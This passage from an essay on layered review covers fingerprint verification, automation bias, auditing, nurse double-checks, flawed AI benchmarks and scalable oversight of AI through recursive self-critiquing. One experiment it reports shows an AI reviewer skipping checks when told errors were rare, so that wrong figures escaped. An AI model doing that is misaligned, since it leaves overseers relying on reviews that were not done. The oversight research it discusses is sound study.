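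It is hard to tell from this case how much blind verification would have helped. A blind verifier would have felt no pressure to agree with Green but would have seen the same ten details. But the prints also differed in ways that the Inspector General thought should have stopped the identification, and someone with no conclusion to defend might have taken those differences more seriously. Green also counted five further details as matches after seeing Mayfield's prints, though the Madrid print on its own gave little or no support for them. Hiding Green's conclusion would not stop a verifier from doing the same, because he would still have Mayfield's prints in front of him. To prevent this, the verifier would have to record what he saw in the Madrid print before looking at Mayfield's.

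Blind verification is also harder to arrange than it sounds. If a laboratory asks for verification only when an examiner has declared a match, the request reveals the examiner's conclusion. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI Laboratory announced blind verification with decoy non-matches, so a verifier could no longer assume that the prints matched.

Independent second opinions seem to work well on fingerprints in general. The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* describes a study by the Miami-Dade police in which examiners were very accurate on their own. With verification by an independent reviewer, they made no false identifications and missed 3% of true matches. These results don't show how much depended on the reviewer not knowing the first answer. A zero rate in ordinary test cases also wouldn't rule out another error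 like the one in the Mayfield case, which depended on an exceptionally close lookalike.

A medical study gives more direct evidence that a wrong answer can mislead a good reviewer. In the study, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding the AI judge's verdict from the clinicians who audit it. If disagreements trigger a further check, they also recommend re-reviewing a random sample of the agreements, because both sides may have made the same mistake.

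The department head can't do his whole review without seeing the statistician's notes, since his job is to review them. But he could judge 30 of the 1,000 answers before opening her notes, then compare his judgments with hers. This would take about a day. If the company had planted a few errors among the 30, he would learn something about how often they both miss the same ones.

### How much people check when others are checking too

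Social loafing is psychologists' term for making less effort in a group than alone. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as they did alone.

A machine can take the place of the other person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

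In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students flew simple simulated flights while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those six, and students with it to 65%. The aid still improved overall performance from 84% to 89%, because it was right about most of the other events. The experiment was in effect a two-level review with a machine at the first level, and adding the machine made the people at the second level much worse at catching the errors it missed.

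In another experiment by Skitka, two-person crews did not differ significantly from individuals in how many unannounced events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. The 144 students flew as 48 crews and 48 individuals, all with the aid. Both crew members were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

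Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a crew should have missed only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a gain that large, but could have missed a small one. The results don't show why there was no such gain. The crew members may have relied on each other or on the aid, or the co-pilot may have been busy with the multiplication, much as a department head may be busy with other work.

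Skitka's participants were students earning course credit. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) tested professional aircrews in a cockpit setting and found that automation bias persisted. Skitka notes that the parallel NASA study of pilots, evidently the same one, had no group of pilots flying alone, so its comparison with solo performers relies on earlier experiments and is weaker than the one with students. In both studies, a reminder on the display to verify the aid's instructions had no effect. Students whom Skitka had taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) and missed just as many unannounced events, but Mosier et al. found no benefit from training at all.

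### How much checking is worth doing

Not all relaxation is laziness. If the statistician has already removed most of the errors, it makes sense for the head to spend less time on each answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. It has one reviewer, who can search a draft for as long as he likes. If the draft contains an error, he takes κ minutes on average to find it, and his chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially as he searches. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on. If a share q of drafts are wrong, the reviewer minimises the total time lost by checking each draft for

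V = κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ / (c − R)

and by not checking at all if q is below q†. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%.

With 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, q is 10% and the statistician should spend about 12 minutes on each answer, which leaves about 8.5 wrong answers undetected. If a better AI system halves the number of errors, she should spend about three and a half minutes less on each answer, and she will still miss about 8.5. In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile at all, a better system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors she misses.

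Lijo doesn't consider a second level of review, but the formula implies that the head shouldn't check the answers again if he has the same costs and abilities as the statistician. She stops when 0.85% of the answers are still wrong, which is exactly the rate at which further checking is no longer worthwhile for either of them. An extra minute of his time is worth no more than an extra minute of hers, so if the company wanted fewer errors, it could just tell her to keep checking.

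In the model, a second level makes sense when the two reviewers differ. Suppose the statistician acts as if an escaped error wastes 100 minutes, because other people will have to deal with it. She then spends only three minutes on each answer and leaves 56 errors. A head who counts the full 600 minutes should spend nine more minutes on each answer. Together they spend 12 minutes per answer and leave 8.5 errors, the same as she would have alone if she had counted all 600 minutes. A second level is also worthwhile if the head finds errors faster than she does, or can find errors that she never would. The model leaves out the last case because it assumes that anyone who searches long enough finds every error, which is untrue of the invisible errors in the earlier example.

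A reviewer who underestimates the error rate can check too little. If the statistician thinks only 1% of the answers are wrong when the true figure is 10%, she spends less than a minute on each and leaves about 85 of the 100 errors. She saves about 12 minutes per answer, but the company loses 33.5 minutes per answer once it has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold does much less harm, wasting about seven minutes per answer, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume the work is worse than it looks. The exact figures depend on the exponential search, but Lijo proves that for any search pattern, trusting the drafts too much never improves quality and never lengthens the review.

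Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the results are not evidence about people. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts and at most one planted error. It could look up any line of the accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each escaped error as ten hours. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and Lijo told the reviewer so, it always checked and no error escaped. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. These errors escaped because the reviewer looked less often; it still corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error.

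The reviewer also behaved more crudely than the model predicts. In almost every brief it checked either nothing or everything, switching near the error rate at which a full check would be worthwhile. Its instructions had set up that calculation, and a reviewer without explicit prices might act differently. A warning had little effect. In a further run on the same 40 briefs, Lijo again gave the reviewer the 3% figure but told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the briefs it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. He cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection but warning about it did not. This also supports blind review. Display reminders failed in the cockpit experiments, which suggests that warnings may work no better on people.

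People may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they try just as hard. Lijo mentions that psychologists have found this "low-prevalence effect" in human search, though his experiment couldn't test for it. If it applies to reading answers about side effects, a good statistician makes the head's job harder by leaving him few errors to find. Planted errors would help with this as well as with measurement, because he would come across errors more often.

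Before he relaxes, the head needs to know how many errors the statistician leaves, and her reputation is not enough to establish that. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts, all error-free, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The head would therefore need someone capable of finding what the statistician missed to recheck 352 answers she has passed.

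## What layered review has caught in auditing, medicine and test-writing

Accounting researchers have tested auditors with planted, or seeded, errors, much as the department head would need to test the statistician. An audit firm checks a company's accounts in stages. Staff auditors, the most junior, do much of the testing and record what they checked, found and concluded in working papers. A senior reviews the papers, a manager reviews them again, and a partner signs the firm's opinion on the accounts. In a typical experiment, auditors from one or more of these ranks review hypothetical working papers that contain seeded errors.

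Most of these experiments sort errors into two types. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) describes mechanical errors as wrong calculations, or figures copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file. Finding them takes little judgement. Conceptual errors are misapplied procedures or misread results, and there may be nothing on the page to draw attention to them. If the preparer left out a calculation, the reviewer has to know that it belonged there. The dropout error in the drug company's safety report is conceptual, since every sum in the draft may be right. A patient count that doesn't match the table it came from would be a mechanical error.

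### Who finds which errors

In 1994 Robert Ramsay reported that audit managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors but worse at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with seniors identifying conceptual errors more accurately than staff auditors but mechanical errors less accurately. From the two experiments, Harding and Trotman describe a steady move towards conceptual review as auditors rise from staff to senior to manager.

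Harding and Trotman explain that more experienced people are worse at spotting a wrong sum because reviewers of different ranks bring different templates to the papers and so look for different things. Lack of recent practice could add to this. In a dissertation, *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) had accounting students review working papers with seeded errors. Students who had first prepared some basic audit work found more of the mechanical errors than students who had only reviewed. Carrasco was worried about large firms that send basic work to off-site service centres, in some cases as much as a fifth of core audit work, because their junior auditors then have to review tasks they have never done. A drug company that lets an AI system write every first draft runs a similar risk with its junior statisticians.

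Carrasco's students also found more errors when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if the students had prepared similar work beforehand. In the experiments on social loafing, other people's presence made performance worse. The results probably differ because the auditor might judge the students, whereas the other people in a loafing experiment share the job.

If auditors of different ranks find different things, a mixed pair should beat two people of the same rank. Harding and Trotman tested this with composite groups, which pool the findings of people who worked separately. The combined findings of a staff auditor and a senior were better than those of two seniors or two staff auditors. The statistician and the physician had the same advantage over two statisticians in the last section's invented example. A firm that assumes its more senior people are simply better would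 not expect a mixed pair to beat two seniors.

Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, report that the combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone, which they take as evidence for hierarchical review. But almost any second reader will catch something the first missed, so this result by itself doesn't show that the second reader should hold a higher rank. Showing that requires a comparison with pairs of reviewers of the same rank.

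Bamber and Ramsay mainly asked whether firms should go further and divide the review work between ranks. The professional literature advised seniors to concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones, in line with what each rank is good at. This could also save money, since audit managers spend more than half their time reviewing working papers. Bamber and Ramsay had 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm review a realistic set of papers. Half of them concentrated on the type of error recommended for their rank, and the other half looked for both types.

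The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. *Workpaper Reviews* (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001), a later summary for practitioners, adds that they also took longer on average, so their reviews would have cost the firm more.

It isn't obvious why narrowing the task should slow people down, but each kind of error may be a clue to the other. Suppose the safety report gives 412 patients in one table and 377 in another. Someone checking sums will see a mismatch, and someone thinking about methods will ask where the other 35 patients went. A statistician told to leave methods to the head may correct the number and move on, while a head told to leave the sums to the statistician never sees the mismatch. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that reviewers will do a narrower job better, even when it is the job they are good at. Seniors and managers seem to complement each other best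 when both review the whole file.

### Experts outside their own industry

*Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) added two conditions that earlier experiments had mostly left out. The auditors specialised in particular industries and reviewed papers both inside and outside their specialisation. The study also compared real teams of a senior and a manager with nominal teams, formed afterwards by pooling the findings of seniors and managers who had worked individually. A nominal team shows what two people could catch if neither influenced the other.

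Within their own industry, the auditors performed as the earlier experiments would predict. Seniors found mechanical errors and managers found conceptual ones, so each added to what the team caught. Owhoso and colleagues found that the auditors were not effective at detecting errors outside their industry.

This experiment is about the closest we have to a test of how much a review suffers from Bendor and Swistak's Weberian tension, where the reviewer lacks the specialty under review. The auditors were only slightly outside their field. They were trained professionals doing their usual job on an unfamiliar kind of client, a much smaller gap than the one between the drug company's statistician and its finance-trained chair. If that gap is enough to spoil a review, the chair is unlikely to review the statistician's work well. But this is only one experiment, and the auditors might have done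 better with an hour to read about the industry.

The comparison between real and nominal teams bears on the second reviewer's independence. When reviewers worked in their own industry, real teams caught fewer mechanical errors than nominal ones but about as many conceptual errors. Outside it, they caught fewer of both. This is what one would expect if each member relied a little on the other, and the loss was smallest where the reviewers knew the subject and the errors needed judgement. For the drug company, this suggests that the head can safely read the statistician's notes before judging her methods only if he knows biostatistics. If he doesn't, he may catch even less than the little he would have found alone.

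### About half the errors

Gold and colleagues summarise this research as showing that detection rates rarely exceed 50% of the seeded errors, even in highly simplified experiments. They also cite Owhoso and colleagues for a 75% rate among industry specialists looking for errors common in their industry. A page later, they cite the same experiment for rates below 50% in somewhat more realistic settings.

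The two figures are compatible if they describe different reviewers or different errors. Owhoso and colleagues found a large difference between auditors working inside and outside their specialisation. The 75% figure is therefore probably what specialists achieved on familiar material, and the lower figure is probably an average that includes less favourable conditions, though Gold and colleagues do not say this. If so, 75% is close to a best case, and a company whose reviewers lack the specialty, or whose errors are unusual, should expect to catch half of them or fewer.

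Both numbers depend on how the studies were designed. Researchers choose which errors to plant, and easier ones would raise the detection rate. Unlike real reviewers, participants see one invented file and can't phone the client, but they also know they are being studied. The 50% figure is safest as a warning against assuming that a qualified reviewer with the file will find nearly everything. Reviewers may well assume this about themselves, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that audit reviewers are overconfident in their judgements about errors. A second level of review would not halve the remaining errors, because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

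The detection rate also leaves out errors that people avoid because they expect a review. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they knew that someone would review it. The drug company can hope for the same effect on its statistician, who knows that the head will read her notes, but it has no comparable evidence that its drafting system produces better drafts when they will be reviewed.

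### When the reviewer knows the preparer

Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found a more complicated pattern than reviewers going easy on people they know. They looked at classification errors, which are wrong decisions about individual items in a sample, and conclusion errors, which are wrong conclusions about the whole set of items from which the sample came.

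Reviewers who didn't know the preparer redid more of the preparer's work but didn't detect more classification errors. Reviewers who did know the preparer detected more conclusion errors on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one. Familiar reviewers did better on the complex task than on the routine one, while unfamiliar reviewers did worse on the complex task.

So familiarity helped, at least where the work was hard. A head who has worked with the statistician for years may know which of her judgements need a second look and can spend his time on those, while a stranger has to start by redoing her calculations. The result doesn't count against blind review, because knowing who prepared a file is different from knowing what the last reviewer concluded about it. But it does show that redoing more of the work is a poor sign of a better review, which matters to anyone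 who judges reviewers by the length of their notes.

Preparers also know their reviewers, and may shape working papers to suit them, a practice accounting researchers call stylisation. Gold and colleagues report that a 2003 experiment by Tan and Trotman found that detection depended on both how preparers had stylised the papers and how sensitive the reviewer was to stylisation. In *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005) studied the practice among experienced seniors and managers at a public-sector audit body. These auditors believed that reviewers differed considerably in their focus, and said they changed both the presentation and the content of their papers to match. They were less aware of others stylising papers for them.

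That asymmetry is a problem for a review chain. If the head always asks about sample size, then after a few reports the statistician's notes will open with two careful pages on it. The head will find his questions answered and may conclude that she has been thorough, when he has learned mainly that she knows what he asks. If he never asks about dropouts, she will learn from his notes on past reports to cut that check first. An occasional review by someone whose habits she doesn't know would help, as would a question the head has never asked before.

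An experiment by Vicky Hoffman and Michele Frank suggests that audit reviewers sometimes give the audit team the benefit of the doubt even when they are trying not to, according to Compliance Week. Hoffman and Frank gave nearly 120 managers and senior managers at Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) a hypothetical audit with a $1.2 million inventory writedown, and asked whether they agreed with the team's conclusion. This is consistent with the cockpit experiments in the last section, in which reminders to verify the automated aid had no effect.

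### Errors that turn up after the review

Someone may also notice an error after the review is over. For example, an auditor might reopen a file to answer a question or tidy it for storage, and see a mistake that every reviewer let through. The firm benefits only if the auditor mentions it.

Gold and colleagues gave a case to 198 junior auditors at a Big Four firm in Germany, who had about ten months of audit experience on average. In the case, they were tidying working papers before a last quality check when they learned that a calculation projecting errors in a sample to the whole inventory was wrong or missing. With the correction, the accounts overstated income by €998,000. The audit's materiality threshold, the size at which an error counts as significant for the accounts as a whole, was €1,000,000. The client's president and the auditors' managing partner both wanted as few adjustments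 as possible. Gold and colleagues then asked each auditor how likely they were to report the problem, from 0 to 10.

The experiment varied whether an error was mechanical or conceptual, whether it was the auditor's own or a colleague's, and whether the office treated mistakes as something to learn from or blamed people for them. Auditors were more willing to report a colleague's error, but not their own, when the office treated mistakes as something to learn from. They were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's only when the office blamed people for mistakes. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

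The last result is discouraging, because conceptual errors are the kind junior people are least likely to notice. Gold and colleagues had predicted this result for an auditor's own errors. Misunderstanding a method suggests incompetence in a way that an arithmetic slip doesn't, and a friendly office doesn't remove the worry about looking incompetent.

The size of the possible misstatement also mattered. When the researchers then told participants about a further €300,000 of sampling uncertainty, which raised the possible misstatement to nearly €1.3 million, virtually all of them said they would be very likely to report it. Silence seems to be a risk mainly when someone can still call the error immaterial. But participants were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary firm, and it is easier to say you would report a colleague than to do it.

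Gold and colleagues also point out that an auditor who reports an error after review exposes the supervisors who approved the file. Each added level of review gives more people a chance to catch an error early, but also makes it more awkward to report one later. If the statistician notices the dropout error before anyone has read her notes, she corrects them and nobody minds. If she notices it after the head has summarised them and the board has signed, correcting it means telling two sets of superiors that they approved something wrong.

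### What inspectors find in finished audits

Experiments can't show how many poor audits real firms let through. The best American evidence comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors select some finished audits and look for what its reports call Part I.A deficiencies, cases where they believe the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. These audits have already passed through the firm's own levels of review, so each deficiency is also one that those reviews failed to correct.

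These rates for the Big Four come from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Inspection year | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
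| 2025 | 8% |

The two next-largest firms did much worse in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they reviewed and 33% of the Grant Thornton audits, down from 86% and 54% two years earlier. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and it found deficiencies in 66% of those it reviewed in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the sample was 103 audits by 61 firms.

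The rate among all audits is probably lower than these percentages, because inspectors choose most audits for looking risky. A deficiency also means that the auditor had too little evidence, and the accounts may still be correct. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a company restating its accounts. The Center represents the audit profession and has an interest in the milder reading, but the distinction is fair. By Ho and Flook's figures, about 39 of those 312 audits had a Part I.A deficiency. In nearly all of those 39, the firm's reviewers had approved an opinion without adequate support, and no restatement followed. The drug company's board would be in the same position if the statistician skipped the dropout check and the drug turned out to be harmless anyway.

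The deficiency rate also doesn't show what share of problems the internal reviewers missed. Calculating that share requires knowing how many problems they caught and had the team fix before signing, and inspection reports don't include that number. A firm with careless staff could have the same deficiency rate as a firm with careful staff if its reviewers caught a larger share of the problems.

The sudden fall in 2025 raises another difficulty, because inspection is itself a level of review and its standards can change. EY, whose rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years, told Ho and Flook that the result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and people. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on the improvement. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a combined rate of 14% to 17%, and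 the post puts the odds of the Big Four's fall being random at 1 in 14,000, a calculation its author made with an AI model and then checked. The fall reflects a real change in either the audits or the inspections.

The post leans towards a change in the inspections as the explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to contest it before the board decides on the final text. The four reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date, which would fit with some firms having persuaded the board to remove findings. The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The confidentiality also makes the numbers hard to use, because outsiders see only the findings that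 survived. If the public could compare the inspectors' drafts with the final reports, it would be easy to tell whether the audits had improved or the top level of review had become more lenient.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals use a simpler arrangement for risky medicines. One nurse prepares a dose, and a second checks it before the patient gets it. If the second nurse works out the dose herself from the prescription, this is re-reading at level one. If the first nurse shows her the syringe and says what is in it, the second nurse is more like the FBI's second fingerprint examiner, who knew the first examiner's answer.

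Hospitals and regulators widely require double-checks, but *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that nurses often don't do them independently and skip them when there are competing demands. Evidence on whether double-checking is effective is therefore hard to interpret, because a study may compare wards with and without a rule, even though the effect depends on whether nurses follow it.

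The best-known comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. If the second check accounts for the whole difference, it stopped 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached a patient, or one error for about every 1,160 double-checks. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. Preventing one wrong dose in 1,160 is hardly worth the effort for a mild painkiller but might be well worth it for chemotherapy.

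*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* gives an estimate of similar size for one type of error. Nurses double-checked 260 prescriptions, of which 11 had omitted doses, and the authors conclude that double-checking reduced the risk of an omission by 30%. The study was observational, so the double-checked prescriptions may have differed from the others in some other way, such as being handled on better-staffed shifts.

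*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that began letting one nurse give medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months of single-checking, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few errors to detect anything but a large change. The study also relied on incident reports, which leave out errors the nurses missed.

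A systematic review cited in the intensive-care study found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it reviewed had failed to define independent checking or find out whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues, probably the same one, as showing that double-checking "as implemented by nurses" is not effective. The first summary fits the evidence better, because the few studies with numbers point to a modest benefit, and they mostly tested a rule that people followed loosely. How much two independent checks would catch remains largely unknown.

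Even when the rule does little good, it takes up a second nurse's time and attention. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* notes that it can also diffuse responsibility, so that each nurse trusts the other to have looked. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, ranks checklists and double-checks fourth out of seven ways to reduce errors, and advises hospitals to use double-checks judiciously and in a standard way. A hospital that required them only for its most dangerous drugs would at least have time to insist that the second nurse start from the prescription.

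### Answer keys that experts had approved

AI developers also depend on expert review for the tests they use to measure their systems. A test set is a collection of problems with a way of marking the answers. If the marking is wrong, a correct answer can count as a failure. Several prominent test sets went through human review before release, but later audits still found many errors.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each based on a real fault in published software. An AI system has to write a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having 93 software developers check problems from a larger, automatically collected set. Three developers looked at each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious flaw, such as a vague description or tests that would reject a valid solution. In theory, three parallel reviews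 at level one, combined under such a strict rule, should have let few bad problems through.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that AI models often failed to solve, and those with broken tests were bound to be among them. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed, although three developers had approved each problem.

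The later auditors had an advantage over the original developers because, by 2026, capable models had repeatedly failed some of these problems, so the auditors knew where to look. The original developers had to imagine every valid fix that a test might wrongly reject. This is the hardest kind of conceptual task, since those fixes don't appear in the material under review. Tracking results across many attempts, much as someone at the drug company might watch for patterns across reports, exposed errors that case-by-case review had missed.

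People also verified the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI, and added context to make them solvable. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 30% of the tasks. OpenAI's own models are evaluated on these tests, so it benefits when failures are traced to flawed tasks, and outside engineers might use a different standard for what counts as a flaw.

No such conflict explains the errors in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them for correctness and ambiguity. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch had good reason to want its test to be sound, and its reviewers had the right specialty, but the problems were hard enough that a competent mathematician could find a flawed one convincing. The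 share of problems with wrong stored answers may be lower than 42%, since an error can also lie in a problem's wording.

People wrote most of the material in all three sets, including the faulty tests and the mathematics, so these audits are evidence about how well experts review other experts' work. They provide little direct evidence about reviewing what AI systems write. Like the inspection rates, they count only the errors that remained after review, and the original reviewers may have removed many more than they missed. The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified certainly removed a great many. But users of the finished set need to know how many errors remain, and approval by three developers turned out to be a poor guide to that.

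## Judging a review instead of the work itself

Unlike the experts in the last section, the drug company's department head and board don't fully understand the work they approve. They might still be useful if judging a review is easier than doing one, because the head could then judge the statistician's review, and the board could judge the head's assessment of it. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, have made this argument explicit and started to test it.

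### Why a critique might be easier to judge

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, set out the argument, which has four steps:

1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. A critique is itself a piece of work.
3. So judging a critique is easier than writing one.
4. The same holds for a critique of a critique, and so on up, until the task is easy enough for someone who could never have checked the original work.

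Some work is easier to check than to produce. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. A safety report is different, because nothing in it proves that it is right. To confirm that it has no serious error, the statistician has to think of everything that could be wrong, including things the draft never mentions, and that may take as much knowledge as writing it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which surveys the training of AI models on people's ratings, notes that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

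Checking an error that a critique points out is easier than finding it, but noticing an error the critique missed is no easier than it would be without the critique. Suppose the statistician writes that table 9 counts patients who left the trial early as uninjured, and explains why this matters. The head can turn to table 9 and see that she is right, though he would never have noticed the error himself. If she writes that she found no serious errors, he can confirm this only by searching the report, which is the job he couldn't do.

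Even if each level of review is easier than the one below, the task may never become easy enough. Suppose checking the draft has a difficulty of 100, judging that check 80, and the next levels 70 and 65, with each drop half the size of the last. The difficulty never falls below 60, so a board member who can handle at most 50 cannot do the job at any level.

The judgement at the top must also be a reliable guide to the work at the bottom. If a chain has five steps and each is independently sound 90% of the time, all five are sound only 59% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies such chains among AI systems, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. It models the chance of success at each step as depending on the abilities of both the overseer and the model it oversees.

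### When people judge other people's critiques

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators, and used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese public examinations. At the first level, a participant answered a question and explained the answer. At the second level, a participant read two such answers, wrote a critique of them and gave their own answer. At the third level, a participant saw the question, both answers and two critiques, and gave their own answer.

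On school mathematics, 66.3% of the original answers were right. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% one level higher. Each level took about 15 minutes per question, and participants were more confident at higher levels.

The comparison is not quite fair, because people at higher levels build on other people's work. In mathematics, a critique of critiques takes about 74 minutes of combined labour, while a single answer takes about 15. Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated how well a majority vote would do with the same total effort, either among people who answered separately or among several critics. The table gives the better result of the two votes for each task.

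| Task | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best vote at equal effort | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.2 points |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 4.0 points |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 1.6 points |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 1.0 point |

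Across the five tasks, critiques of critiques beat the best vote by about four questions in 320. Wen and colleagues tried one more level on two of the tasks, and it beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 in mathematics, or about two questions in each.

With only 64 questions per task, someone whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score within about seven points of it, and at 60% the margin is about twelve points. The rise in mathematics from 66% to 91% is too large to be luck, but luck could explain the eight-point rise from critiques to critiques of critiques, and every gain over voting. Critiques of critiques beat single critiques on all five tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times, so there is probably some real improvement. But a company could get most of that improvement by asking several people the same question and taking a vote.

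Participants at every level scored by getting the original question right, and nobody measured whether they had judged the critiques correctly. Those at the top had the full question and everything written at the lower levels, so they could have answered it from scratch, which the board can't do with a one-page summary. The participants also had similar abilities, so the experiment had little of the Weberian tension that makes the board's job hard.

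### When people judge an AI system's critiques

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues had the same participants judge AI outputs on harder mathematics and English questions, where the AI outperformed them. Two versions of the language model Qwen, one about ten times the size of the other, wrote answers, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques. The participants judged the last thing the model had written and gave their own answers.

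| Questions and model | People unaided | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

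People did far better once they could read the AI's answers. Adding AI critiques raised the average by about two points, and adding critiques of critiques did not raise it further. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four conditions and rose in the fourth, but no change was larger than five questions out of 64.

Wen and colleagues conclude that people can oversee an AI system that outperforms them by judging reviews of its work. Their evidence is that people were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging. The average advantage was about five points for answers or critiques, and about two points for critiques of critiques. If they are right, this advantage should persist as the levels of review increase, but the results are too noisy to show whether it does.

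The choice of questions probably helped the participants. Wen and colleagues removed questions that the models always got right or always got wrong. The models got each remaining question right only some of the time, so a participant shown two AI answers would often see them disagree, which is a strong hint that something is wrong. The filter also removed the most dangerous cases for a real reviewer, in which every answer the model writes contains the same error.

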